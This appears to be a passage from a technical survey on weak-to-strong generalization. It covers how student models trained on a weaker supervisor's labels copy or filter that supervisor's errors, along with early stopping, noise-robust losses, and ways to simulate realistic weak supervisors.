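A penalty on large weights can serve the same purpose as early stopping. Moniri and Hassani study ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. In their model, the best $\lambda$ for the supervisor is $\sigma^2\gamma$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in its training labels and $\gamma$ is its number of features divided by its number of training examples. For example, if the noise variance is 1 and the supervisor has 500 features and 1,000 training examples, the best $\lambda$ is 0.5.

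If the supervisor's penalty is at least 0.5, no student with the same kind of penalty can beat it, whatever the size of the student's penalty. A supervisor with a penalty of 0.1 has fitted too much of the noise, and a student can improve on it by adding the missing shrinkage. Any small enough penalty lets a student with fewer features than examples beat the supervisor. A student with more features than examples needs a penalty within a middle range, and in some cases no penalty is enough to beat the supervisor.

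In this model, the student gains by correcting errors caused by the supervisor's poor tuning. This is a concern when comparing PGR across experiments, because a student can easily improve on a supervisor that overfits its training data. A small, well-tuned supervisor and a larger, overfitted one can have the same accuracy, but their students may perform very differently.

A student can beat even a well-tuned supervisor if the student's penalty fits the task better. Moniri and Hassani show this with a weighted penalty that shrinks some directions more than others. They suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could give a large model a similar advantage.

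### The part of the truth that the supervisor lacks

Filtering noise can't recover what the labels never contained. Wu and colleagues prove that even unlimited weak labels leave the student with the imitable error described earlier. Here, that error is the part of the truth that the student's features can express but the supervisor's can't.

Suppose a supervisor has a squared error of 0.4. Estimation noise accounts for 0.1, and the other 0.3 comes from the part of the truth that its features can't express. The student can express everything the supervisor can, plus 0.25 of the missing 0.3, so its error would be 0.05 if it were trained on correct labels. When trained on weak labels, the student has an error of 0.3 if it filters out all the noise, so PGR is $0.1/0.35$, or 0.29. If the supervisor had no estimation noise, PGR would be 0.

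Randomly flipping labels simulates a supervisor whose only defect is noise. An experimenter who does this leaves out the 0.3 and finds that nearly everything is recoverable.

Oliveira and Paquette show that a supervisor's inability to learn even a small part of the truth can prevent most of the improvement. In one of their examples, the truth combines a simple pattern with a faint, more complicated one. The supervisor learns the simple pattern well but has too few features to learn the other. Its total error is small and shrinks as the problem grows, but even the best student improves on it by at most a constant factor, whatever the stopping time. When the supervisor has enough features for every part of the truth, the student's advantage grows without limit as the problem grows.

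Wu and colleagues' proof that students improve assumes that there are no such blind spots and that the truth lies in a few of the models' leading directions. Under these assumptions, a student whose training stops at the best moment recovers almost the entire gap as the supervisor's training set grows.

The assumption about leading directions has some support. Wu and colleagues measured how many leading feature directions each of several pretrained image models needed to keep 90% of its performance, and the better models needed fewer. The assumption that supervisors have no blind spots is much harder to believe for language models. A small model often fails because it lacks knowledge or can't follow a long argument. Retraining it on different examples wouldn't fix those errors, so they aren't estimation noise.

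These theories also assume that features are frozen. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when fine-tuning changed the student's features than when they trained only a final layer. A theory that covers only the final layer therefore leaves part of the effect unexplained.

### When the student's data differ from the supervisor's

Estimation noise can turn into systematic error if the two models train on different mixtures of examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* gives the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, and a minority show the reverse. Both models can represent the right rule, so all the supervisor's error comes from limited, noisy training data.

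Let $\pi_\ell$ be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data and $\pi_u$ its share of the examples that the student trains on. If the test data contain equal numbers of both groups, and the two models encode the background in unrelated ways, then with plenty of weak labels the errors are proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } p + \left(\tfrac12-\pi_\ell\right)^2 D, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\pi_u-\pi_\ell)^2 D.$$

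Here $D$ measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's features, and $p$ is one plus the number of background features the supervisor uses.

When $p=2$, $D=20$ and $\pi_\ell=0.4$, the supervisor's error is proportional to 2.2. If the student's examples have the same 40% minority, the student's error is proportional to 1, less than half the supervisor's. If they have a 10% minority, the student's error is proportional to 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's, and more weak labels don't help.

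The reason is similar to why a fitted line is most accurate near the average of its data. The student can't represent the background as its supervisor does, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour over its own examples. If those examples have the same mixture as the supervisor's training data, much of the noise cancels. If the mixture differs, the student learns the supervisor's behaviour where it is less reliable.

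Experiments on four image datasets mostly matched the theory. The researchers trained only the final layers of pretrained models. Students gained on all four datasets when both they and their supervisors trained on data with the original imbalance, in which the minority made up at most 5% of examples. The gain shrank as the researchers made the students' examples more balanced, even though balancing the data is a standard remedy for this sort of bias.

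The researchers also trained the student again on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises disagreement with a weak label less severely. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the average relative gain on each dataset was between 4% and 12%.

The standard weak-to-strong test avoids the problem because Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, so the supervisor and student saw similar mixtures of examples. People supervising a more capable system would probably have learned from easier cases than those they have to label, which is the unfavourable situation. Uniform random flips can't reveal the problem because they are equally common in every group.

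### Labels that never lead to the right answer

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that a large pretrained model already has several ways of answering, called concepts, and that the target task only requires it to use them in different proportions. For example, the concepts might be a helpful persona and a rude one. The weak supervisor shows which persona to adopt, but its answers in that persona are biased.

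They prove that training on these labels is inconsistent, meaning that the student doesn't converge on the right answers however many labels it gets. The student learns the supervisor's bias along with the persona. The same is true of label refinement, in which the large model sees weakly labelled examples in its prompt and writes new labels for the training set. The large model infers the concept the examples illustrate, but it usually gives some weight to wrong concepts as well.

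An idealised procedure does converge. It estimates the concepts from the strong model's own output, takes only their proportions from the weak labels, and combines the two. The weak labels then identify a behaviour the strong model already has, so their bias matters only if it is large enough to make one concept look like another. Somerstep and colleagues say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

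They tried all three methods with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and four small models as supervisors. For the idealised procedure, they sorted the strong model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak labels. Training directly on the weak labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. The clustering procedure transferred the persona without reducing accuracy.

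Inconsistency rules out a PGR of 1, but the student can still be much better than its supervisor. The experiment also suits the theory unusually well, because a large model can already adopt a persona, and a persona is easy to recognise from a few flawed examples.

### A student that could copy but doesn't

With unlimited labels, Li and Cai's least-squares students copy exactly those errors they can represent and filter out the rest. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* shows that this does not hold for every student. In its counterexample, the student could perfectly reproduce the supervisor's labels, which are barely better than guesses, but it becomes almost perfectly accurate instead.

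The supervisor and student are both linear classifiers with more features than training examples. Each uses the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. The supervisor trains on a few correct labels, and the student trains on many more labels produced by the supervisor. The student has all the supervisor's features, so it could copy the supervisor by using only those. Random label flips wouldn't make an interesting counterexample, because no student can represent them as a function of the input.

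The proof tracks how much of the truth survives in each classifier. Let the true label be the sign of a normally distributed quantity $x_*$. After rescaling, a classifier's score on a new input is $\lambda x_* + z$, where $z$ is independent standard normal noise, and its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda).$$

At $\lambda=0.1$ the accuracy is 53%, and at $\lambda=10$ it is 97%. The supervisor has too few examples for its many features, so its $\lambda$ is close to zero. But its labels are still correct slightly more often than chance, and the true direction stands out more strongly in the student's features. Over many weak labels, this small advantage adds up. The supervisor's errors are spread over a huge number of minor directions, where they have little effect on new inputs.

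The student fits every wrong label in its training set but doesn't repeat the supervisor's errors on new examples, so a perfect fit to the weak labels doesn't prove copying. The student's success also depends on the number of labels. With too few, it does no better than chance. With far more labels than features, according to the paper, a student trained by gradient descent would probably imitate its supervisor, as in the other settings where extra labels eventually do harm.

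The result holds in the limit of very large problems with Gaussian features, and only when the true direction lines up with one of the student's strongest directions. In simulations with 50 correct labels, accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels. According to the paper, real tasks should also show partial improvements, because their true directions rarely line up so neatly.

### Which assumptions hold for which errors

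| Assumption | Random flips | Real weak-model errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of an error doesn't depend on the input | Holds by construction | Fails, because a fixed model's errors are a function of the input | Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy |
| For every input, the correct label is the more likely one | Holds on two-choice tasks if fewer than half the labels flip | Fails on every input the model gets wrong | Follows from the definition of a fixed model |
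| Supervisor and student would make independent errors | Holds | Fails at least partly | Goel and colleagues found more shared errors between supervisors and ceiling models than independence allows |
| Correctly labelled examples have many wrongly labelled neighbours | Holds if neighbourhoods are large | Varies with the class, the student and the choice of neighbours | Lang and colleagues measured expansion of 0.85 and 0.50 for a two-word rule |
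| The supervisor's error is noise that the student can filter out | Holds with enough data | Holds for estimation noise but not for what the supervisor can't represent | Proofs by Wu and colleagues and Oliveira and Paquette for simple models |
| The student can't represent the errors | Holds on new examples | Often fails, though the student may still not copy them | A probe on SciQ copied many errors; *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* proves that a student need not |
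| A different mixture of examples does no harm | Holds for uniform flips with enough data | Can fail, even with unlimited weak labels | Theory and image experiments in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* |
| Longer training on plentiful weak labels does no harm | Holds if the student doesn't memorise labels | Can fail, as the student learns more of the supervisor's error | Simulations by Medvedev and colleagues |

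## Behaviour during training and methods made for noisy labels

In several theories of weak-to-strong generalization, a student that trains for too long loses its advantage over its supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw this in fine-tuned language models, where a student's accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell as it learned its supervisor's errors.

### Accuracy over a training run

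When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, each student was trained for one pass over the data. The student's accuracy usually rose throughout when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose and then started to fall well before the end of the pass.

This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises individual training examples, usually by training on them many times. These students had trained on each example only once. They had learned a pattern in the wrong labels and applied it to the test examples too.

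Burns and colleagues compared each student at the end of training with the same student at its best point, judged by true labels. Stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and about 15 on the language tasks, where students made two passes through the data. They call this cheating because it uses true labels, which wouldn't be available in a real weak-to-strong problem. The best of many noisy measurements also tends to be slightly too high, so the true gains may be smaller.

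How training proceeds depends on the kind of label error. On three datasets, Burns and colleagues tracked how often students agreed with their supervisors, using their equally accurate label sets. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often generalized well at first and then learned the errors. They learned the errors much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. When labels were flipped at random, generalization often improved throughout training.

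Random flips don't guarantee a rising curve, though. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 2,800 images of cats, 2,800 of dogs and 1,400 of cars, with each car labelled "cat" or "dog" at random, and tested them on new images of cats and dogs. Small or shallow networks got worse late in training, as they fitted the labels on the cars. Larger and deeper networks performed best after they had fitted every random label, and hardly got worse afterwards. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

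Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also prove that both outcomes are possible in a simpler model. Which one occurs depends on the balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that lets it fit individual labels. A late fall in accuracy can therefore come from memorisation alone, but a fall within a single pass is better evidence of copying.

### Why weak labels can't show when to stop

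On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues normally decided when to stop training by measuring how well the strong model agreed with weak labels on held-out examples. Using true labels to make that decision gave a PGR about 10 points higher.

If the errors in the weak labels were random flips, held-out weak labels would be a good guide to a student's accuracy, because a more accurate student would also agree with more of those labels, apart from sampling error.

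A weak model makes the same kinds of mistakes on held-out examples as on training examples, so a student gains agreement by copying them. In this made-up example, the supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 90%:

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's correct answers that the student repeats | 96% | 98% |
| Supervisor's errors that the student repeats | 60% | 80% |
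| Agreement with weak labels | 85.2% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 79.2% | 74.6% |
| PGR | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Selecting a student by validation on weak labels gives the later one, although its PGR is half the earlier student's. A perfect student would score lower than both, because it would agree with 70% of the weak labels.

A larger validation set of weak labels would only measure agreement with those labels more precisely, not accuracy. Li and Cai's earlier example showed that it can be impossible to tell without correct labels whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. But a few correct labels can be enough to choose between two stopping points. In the table's example, about 140 would make the difference in accuracy twice its standard error, if the student changed as few answers as the table allows.

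### Scarce and abundant data

*From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses how the amount of weakly labelled data affects the need for early stopping. Each input contains two signals, which can be easy or hard, and a patch of random noise. The weak model is linear and can't learn the hard signals, because each can appear with a plus or a minus sign and the two signs cancel out. It correctly labels nearly all inputs that have an easy signal and guesses on the rest, so if 30% of inputs have only hard signals, about 15% of its labels are wrong. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds of signal.

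When data is scarce, the student fits all its labels, including the wrong ones, mainly by memorising the noise patches. It may still learn the hard signals from inputs that also contain an easy one, as in Shin and colleagues' theory. Above a certain number of examples, the student is almost always right on new inputs even after fitting every wrong label, but below a similar number it keeps making errors on inputs with only hard signals.

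When data is abundant, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise. The paper proves that, early in training, the student reaches a point where it gives the true answer on every training example, including the mislabelled ones. If training stops there, the student is almost perfect on new inputs.

The paper doesn't prove what happens after that point, but in simulations accuracy often fell to about the supervisor's level or lower. The suggested reason is that once the student is confidently right on the correctly labelled examples, those examples barely change its weights. The wrong labels still produce large gradients, so they come to dominate training and the student starts to forget the hard signals.

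In one set of simulations, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. With 75 examples, the student fitted every label but did no better than its supervisor on new inputs. With 2,000, it clearly beat the supervisor. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training and then got worse.

An experiment on altered pictures of digits gave a similar but much less certain result. Students trained for 300 passes on 500 examples were 1.4 points less accurate than their supervisor. Those trained on 1,000 examples were 2.4 points more accurate than the supervisor, and those trained on 2,500 were 0.7 points more accurate. The standard deviation of the students' accuracy between runs was 1.2 to 4.0 points, so the decline from 1,000 to 2,500 examples could be due to chance.

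If the student starts with poor features, there may be no good point to stop training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student whose pretraining puts it close enough to the truth improves until it nears a limit set partly by its supervisor's bias. In their simulations, such students quickly beat the supervisor but then drifted back towards its error, which the proof doesn't predict. A student with a poor starting point never beat the supervisor. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its pretraining. Roughly the first 15 showed essentially no weak-to-strong generalization.

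### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Researchers have developed many methods for training on noisy labels, and some might stop a student from copying the weak model's errors. Each relies on some difference between wrong labels and correct ones.

Loss correction, described earlier, relies on errors being random within each class. Let $q$ be the student's estimate of the probability that an input's weak label is positive. In effect, the correction works back from $q$ to the probability that the true label is positive:

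$$p = \frac{q-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

This correction works when the errors are random. Suppose instead that a fixed weak model mislabels 10% of truly negative reviews ($\rho_0=0.1$) and 40% of truly positive ones ($\rho_1=0.4$), and that the student can predict its labels. Then $q$ is always 0 or 1, and $p$ comes out as −0.2 or 1.8. Neither is a valid probability, and both give the same class as the weak label, so the correction fixes none of the copied mistakes even though the matrix is exactly right.

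A separate matrix for each group of similar inputs could do better. In the earlier film example, the weak model mislabels 300 of the 400 reviews with negations, so both error rates in that group are 0.75. A truly positive review then has $q=0.25$ if the student can't tell which of these reviews the weak model got right. The formula gives $p=(0.25-0.75)/(1-1.5)=1$, which is correct. But this requires knowing that the error rate is 75% and not 25%. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the weak labels fit a 25% error rate equally well if the classes are swapped.

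*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) estimates a language model's error rates without correct labels, for examples that form a network. With GPT-5.4 mini as the annotator, the method's gains were largest on the two datasets where the model's error rates differed between clusters of the same class. The gains were smaller where the annotator's labels were nearly all correct, and the method fell short in one test on another dataset. This is some evidence that modelling where an annotator makes errors can help if the estimates are good enough.

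### Dropping labels that similar examples contradict

Another approach is to filter out examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples before training. This works if most labels among similar examples are correct. With 30% random flips, a group of 25 near-identical questions has about 17 or 18 correct labels, so the filter mostly removes wrong ones. If a weak model gets 15 of the 25 wrong, the filter removes the ten correct labels and leaves only wrong ones. If it gets all 25 wrong, the labels all agree and the filter removes nothing.

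EleutherAI tried three filters with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. One compared each weak label with the labels of the 50 nearest examples in Llama's activations. Another used logistic regression on the activations, and the third was TopoFilter, a published method. Each removed the 10% of examples with the most disagreement, but TopoFilter removed more on seven datasets.

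All three filters gave worse results than training on the unfiltered labels. Removing a tenth of the examples at random would probably have done little harm, so the filters seem to have removed useful labels. Replacing the weak labels with the predictions of the nearest-neighbour or regression model also gave poor results. EleutherAI then used the trained student to relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

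Burns and colleagues instead kept only the 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

They also tried to make students give the same answer to an input and a paraphrase of it. The expansion theory in the previous section suggests this could help, because a student that treats paraphrases alike should be less able to copy isolated errors. They saw no improvement on the language tasks they tried. Perhaps the students already treated most paraphrases alike, or the weak models made the same mistake on both versions.

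### The auxiliary confidence loss

The confidence loss lets a student hold on to an answer that its weak label contradicts. Let $f$ be the student's probability for the positive class and $f_w$ the weak label's. Let $\hat f$ be the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, and let CE be cross-entropy. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f).$$

This is the same as ordinary training with the target $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$, a mixture of the weak label and the student's own answer. Suppose the student gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 and the weak label gives it 0.2. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.2. With $\alpha=0.25$ the target is 0.4, so the student still switches to "negative". With $\alpha=0.5$ the target is 0.6, so the student becomes less confident but keeps its answer. With $\alpha=0.75$ the target is 0.8, the student's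 current probability.

For a single example, an $\alpha$ above one half lets the student keep its current answer, right or wrong. The method helps only if the student has found the right answer before it learns the supervisor's error. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually over the first fifth of training, from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and from 0 to 0.5 for the others. This gives the student time to learn what the task is from the weak labels.

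They also set the rounding cut-off so that half of each batch counted as positive. This relied on the classes being balanced, and it kept the student from reinforcing one answer for everything. In their early tests, confidence losses did badly on highly unbalanced data.

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also made the choice of stopping point matter less. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, choosing that point with true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points under ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

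In the earlier test with the weak label in the prompt, the confidence loss gave an average PGR of only $0.046 \pm 0.108$, compared with around 0.8 on the original prompts. One would expect this if students learned to repeat the label before $\alpha$ became large, since the loss would then reinforce the copied answers.

EleutherAI found that the loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the evidence for a typical improvement was weak. A one-sided t-test gave $p=0.135$ and a one-sided Wilcoxon test gave $p=0.079$. By a simple count, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only about 1.3% of the time if wins and losses were equally likely. The other two tests also consider the size of each difference, so some of the five losses were probably large. EleutherAI had expected little effect with models of this size, given Burns and colleagues' results for smaller students. (Its other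 experiments, including the filters, used the confidence loss by default, so they don't show whether filtering would help with plain cross-entropy.)

Results from other tests are also mixed. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement with $\alpha=0.2$ for GPT-2 students on a task about harmless replies. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), which tested properties related to trustworthiness, students tended to get worse as the maximum $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1.

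### Why success on injected noise may not carry over

Noise-robust losses give less weight to labels that the student finds improbable. A common one, generalized cross-entropy, has a setting $k$ between 0 and 1. As *Fine tuning Pre trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels* (2023) explains, it behaves like ordinary cross-entropy when $k$ is near 0 and like mean absolute error when $k$ is 1. If the student gives the training label a probability of $u$, the loss is

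$$\frac{1-u^k}{k},$$

and its gradient is $u^k$ times that of ordinary cross-entropy. At $k=0.7$, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.01 gets about 4% of its usual weight, and one at 0.9 gets about 93%.

Generalized cross-entropy reduces the weight of labels to which the student assigns low probability. This suits random flips, because a student that hasn't memorised them gives them low probability. But a student that has learned to predict its supervisor's mistakes assigns those labels high probability, so they keep nearly their full weight. The loss also reduces the weight of correct labels on hard examples that the student still gets wrong. Burns and colleagues tried it and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy, though they didn't tune it fully.

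Limiting what the student can memorise has a similar weakness. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which methods that train only a few extra weights, such as LoRA, generally withstood label noise better than full fine-tuning. They attributed this to the methods' limited capacity to memorise. On weak-model labels, Burns and colleagues found no benefit from LoRA of any size and no significant benefit from dropout or stronger weight decay. A student needs much less capacity to learn one simple rule behind many errors than to memorise each error separately.

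Some methods that work on random label errors also work on human ones, as DivideMix did on CIFAR-10. But human errors differ from a fixed model's because another crowd worker would often have labelled the same image correctly, while the model would give it the same wrong label every time.

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, tested noisy-label methods on labels from language models. Two large models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, labelled the names in four datasets, and much smaller models trained on the results. Although the supervisors were larger than the students, there was still a gap to recover, because small models trained on correct labels beat the supervisors. On OntoNotes, the supervisor's F1 was 66.2, a student trained on its labels scored 65.5, and a student trained on correct labels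 scored 82.0, which gives a PGR of about −0.04. On the other three datasets, PGR was between −0.49 and 0.08, so ordinary training recovered almost none of the gap.

Four existing losses, including generalized cross-entropy, hardly helped. With DistilBERT as the student, their average F1 on each dataset stayed within 1 point of ordinary cross-entropy. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried ignoring every label that the student disagreed with and that a confidence threshold marked as doubtful. This changed average F1 by −5.2 to +0.2 points compared with ordinary training.

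Ignoring only certain kinds of disagreement worked better. The best version for each dataset gained 0.8 to 2.0 points, but these versions were selected by test score. Choosing a version in advance requires knowing which errors are most common, and measuring that requires some correct labels. The recommended default ignores doubtful cases where the label is "not a name" but the student predicts a name. It gained about 1 point on three datasets and lost 0.2 on the fourth.

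They also used the correct labels to test how much a perfect filter could help. When they removed every wrong label, students performed nearly as well as those trained on correct data. So in this task, most of the harm came from training on wrong labels, and having no labels for the mislabelled words mattered little. Removing only the wrong labels that the student currently disagreed with also helped, but less. This leaves in the wrong labels that the student already reproduces, which a method based on disagreement can't find.

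## Building and checking a simulated supervisor

Experimenters can simulate a weak supervisor in several ways that keep the control they get from random label flips but produce errors more like a real model's. These methods differ in how much the wrong labels depend on the input, and each lacks some feature of a real weak model.

### Flips that follow a class pattern

The matched class-conditional noise described earlier is the smallest improvement on random flips. The experimenter estimates the weak model's transition matrix on fresh examples with correct labels and draws random errors from it. Class balance then can't explain a difference between the two students, but the errors still don't depend on an example's content.

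An experimenter who has no weak model to copy can flip labels to an easily confused class. Khan and Misri did this by giving each option a fixed partner, which had to be an adjacent level on ordered scales such as urgency. These flips did more harm than uniform ones, but they too depend only on the class, and on a two-choice task they are the same as uniform flips because there is only one wrong option. Real errors also follow a less regular pattern. The crowd workers in Wei and colleagues' study often confused a few pairs, such as trucks and automobiles, and spread their other errors thinly over the remaining classes.

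Khan and Misri set the error rate in a way worth copying. They draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each example and change the label if the number is below the error rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% then keeps all the old errors and adds new ones.

### Flips on examples that a model finds hard

The experimenter trains a reference model on correct labels, then flips labels more often where that model is less confident. For example, flipping 10% of the labels in the easier half of the data and 40% in the harder half makes 25% of all labels wrong.

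Both rates are below one half, so a student with enough data can still average the errors out, even though the noise looks realistic. To create errors that averaging won't remove, the experimenter has to flip most of the labels in some region, as Burns and colleagues did with the examples on which their ceiling model was least confident. But a small model may fail on quite different examples from those. Choosing examples by the small model's own confidence would solve that problem, but it requires training the small model, and the experimenter could then use that model's labels instead of simulating them.

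### Supervisors that lack some features

In Burns and colleagues' SciQ experiment, the supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first $k$ of the student's features. Changing $k$ changes the probe's accuracy. Its errors come from missing information, as many of a small model's errors do.

The weakness of this simulation is that the student can represent every one of the supervisor's errors exactly. Nobody has shown that a large language model can do this with a small model's errors. The first $k$ activations are also an arbitrary choice, unlikely to match the gaps in a small model's knowledge. A less extreme version would give the student only some of the supervisor's features, along with others of its own. The supervisor's accuracy would stay the same, but the student could copy less of its error.

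Li and Cai simulated a set of supervisors and measured the rank correlation between their accuracy and their value to a student. It was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Simulating supervisors with unstructured errors may therefore make accuracy look like a better guide to their value than it is.

### Pools of imperfect raters

Gu and colleagues train their pool of models on correct labels for roughly half of a dataset, then use the pool to label the other half. They control the error rate by varying the models' architecture, training length, learning rate and batch size.

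To test how realistic the simulated labels were, Gu and colleagues used CIFAR10-H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. People were wrong only 4.8% of the time, so the researchers repeated the human errors until the error rate matched that of the simulated labels. They then measured the total variation distance between the human and simulated labels for each image, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

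| Error rate | Random flips | Class-conditional flips | Pool of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 | 0.766 | 0.742 |

The pool was closest to people each time, but its distance was only 6% to 13% smaller than that of random flips. Two sets of labels that are each 13% wrong can be at most 0.26 apart, so 0.180 is still a large distance.

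More realistic errors weren't always more harmful. On two-choice tasks, most training methods did worse with the pool's errors than with random flips at the same rate, but on CIFAR-100 most did better. Gu and colleagues suggest that on two-choice tasks the pool mislabels examples near the boundary between the classes, where correct labels matter most. With 100 classes, it mostly confuses similar ones, so it may label a mammal as another mammal but rarely as a vehicle. Weak-to-strong tests mostly use two-choice tasks, so the two-choice result is more relevant to them.

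Choosing raters at random from a pool, instead of using a single weak model, makes the errors partly random again. Krippendorff's alpha, which Gu and colleagues report, measures how far raters agree beyond chance and can show how serious this problem is. On a balanced two-choice task with 25% errors, alpha is about 0.25 if the raters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same errors. When alpha is near 0.25, the labels differ little from correct labels flipped at random.

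### Labels from damaged inputs

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) damage the inputs instead of the raters. They blur, fog or otherwise corrupt an image, and a pool of four models labels the result. The student can train on either the original or the damaged image. The experimenter knows the type and severity of the damage, so they can often trace an error to its cause. For example, specks that close the gaps in a handwritten 5 can make it look like an 8. The benchmark has 90 settings. It also covers census records, whose values Islam and colleagues delete or distort. For film reviews, an experimenter could delete some sentences before a small model labels the rest.

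An optional "clean start" keeps only the examples that every rater labels correctly before the damage. With mild frost on CIFAR-10, this lowers the error rate from 10.1% to 2.8%. Most of the errors without the clean start must therefore be on images that at least one rater had already mislabeled, so the frost explains only a minority of them.

Strong damage often causes images from many classes to get the same label. Moderate Gaussian noise raised the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. Islam and colleagues tested these labels with Co-Teaching, a noisy-label method in which two networks pass each other the examples they fit most easily. Co-Teaching reached 45% accuracy on these labels, compared with 66% on Gu and colleagues' labels, which had nearly the same error rate. Ordinary training differed much less, with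 61% accuracy on these labels and 63% on Gu and colleagues' labels.

Islam and colleagues' explanation is that the wrong labels fit the damaged images, so a network learns them as easily as correct ones. But Co-Teaching did just as badly with the original, undamaged images. The errors' tendency to favour one label may matter more. Random errors drawn from the same class pattern would be a good control.

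Islam and colleagues also report that their labels are closer to human labels than Gu and colleagues' are, but the evidence is weak. In all their CIFAR-10 comparisons, the distance from human labels is within four percentage points of the error rate, so it mostly reflects how many labels are wrong. For Gu and colleagues' labels, they list the published distances, which Gu and colleagues calculated after raising the human error rate to match. If Islam and colleagues compared their own labels with the original human ones, the two sets of distances aren't comparable. They also acknowledge that a different pool of raters might shift the labels towards different classes.

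### Comparing error rates across clusters

Some checks can show whether a simulated supervisor's errors resemble a weak model's, however the supervisor was built. These checks all require correct labels for some examples.

Islam and colleagues measure how much errors vary within a class. Let $p_i$ be the distribution of labels that the raters give example $i$, and let $\bar p_{y_i}$ be the average distribution for its true class. Their score is

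$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \left\| p_i-\bar p_{y_i}\right\|^2,$$

which is 0 if every example in a class has the same chance of each label. The score works only if $p_i$ is known. With a single hard label per example, $p_i$ is all on one class. On a two-choice task with error rate $e$ in both classes, the score is then $2e(1-e)$, or 0.375 at 25% errors, whether the errors come from random flips or a fixed model.

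With one label per example, the experimenter has to group similar examples to estimate error rates. They cluster the examples of each true class by the student's pretrained features and compare the weak model's error rate across clusters. If errors are random within a class, these rates should differ only by chance. At an error rate of 25%, the standard deviation of the rate in a cluster of 200 examples is about 3 percentage points, so nearly all clusters should fall between 19% and 31%. Rates of 5% in one cluster and 60% in another of the same class would rule out class-conditional noise.

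Wei and colleagues turned the cluster comparison described earlier into a formal test. For each of 50 clusters, they measured the distance between the human error pattern and that of random errors with the same transition matrix. They compared this with the distance between two clusterings of the random errors. After ten repetitions, a t-test gave $p = 1.8\times10^{-36}$. The repetitions reused the same photographs, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value implies, though probably still strong.

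Comparing error rates between clusters can miss a pattern that is spread across all of them. If the weak model fails on negations and the clusters correspond to film genres, every cluster may have the same error rate.

### Predicting errors from the student's features

A probe can find finer patterns in the weak labels' errors than clustering can. The experimenter trains a small classifier on the student's features to predict whether the weak label is wrong, then tests it on new examples.

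There is good evidence that real weak models make predictable errors. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether the model's answer was correct. The network's AUC, which is the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 for guessing), was 0.92 on multiple-choice questions, 0.91 on chess puzzles and 0.83 to 0.84 on mathematics. For the multiple-choice questions and the mathematics, the network was trained on one benchmark and tested on another. Students trained on only the labels it rated highest did about as well as students trained on correct labels.

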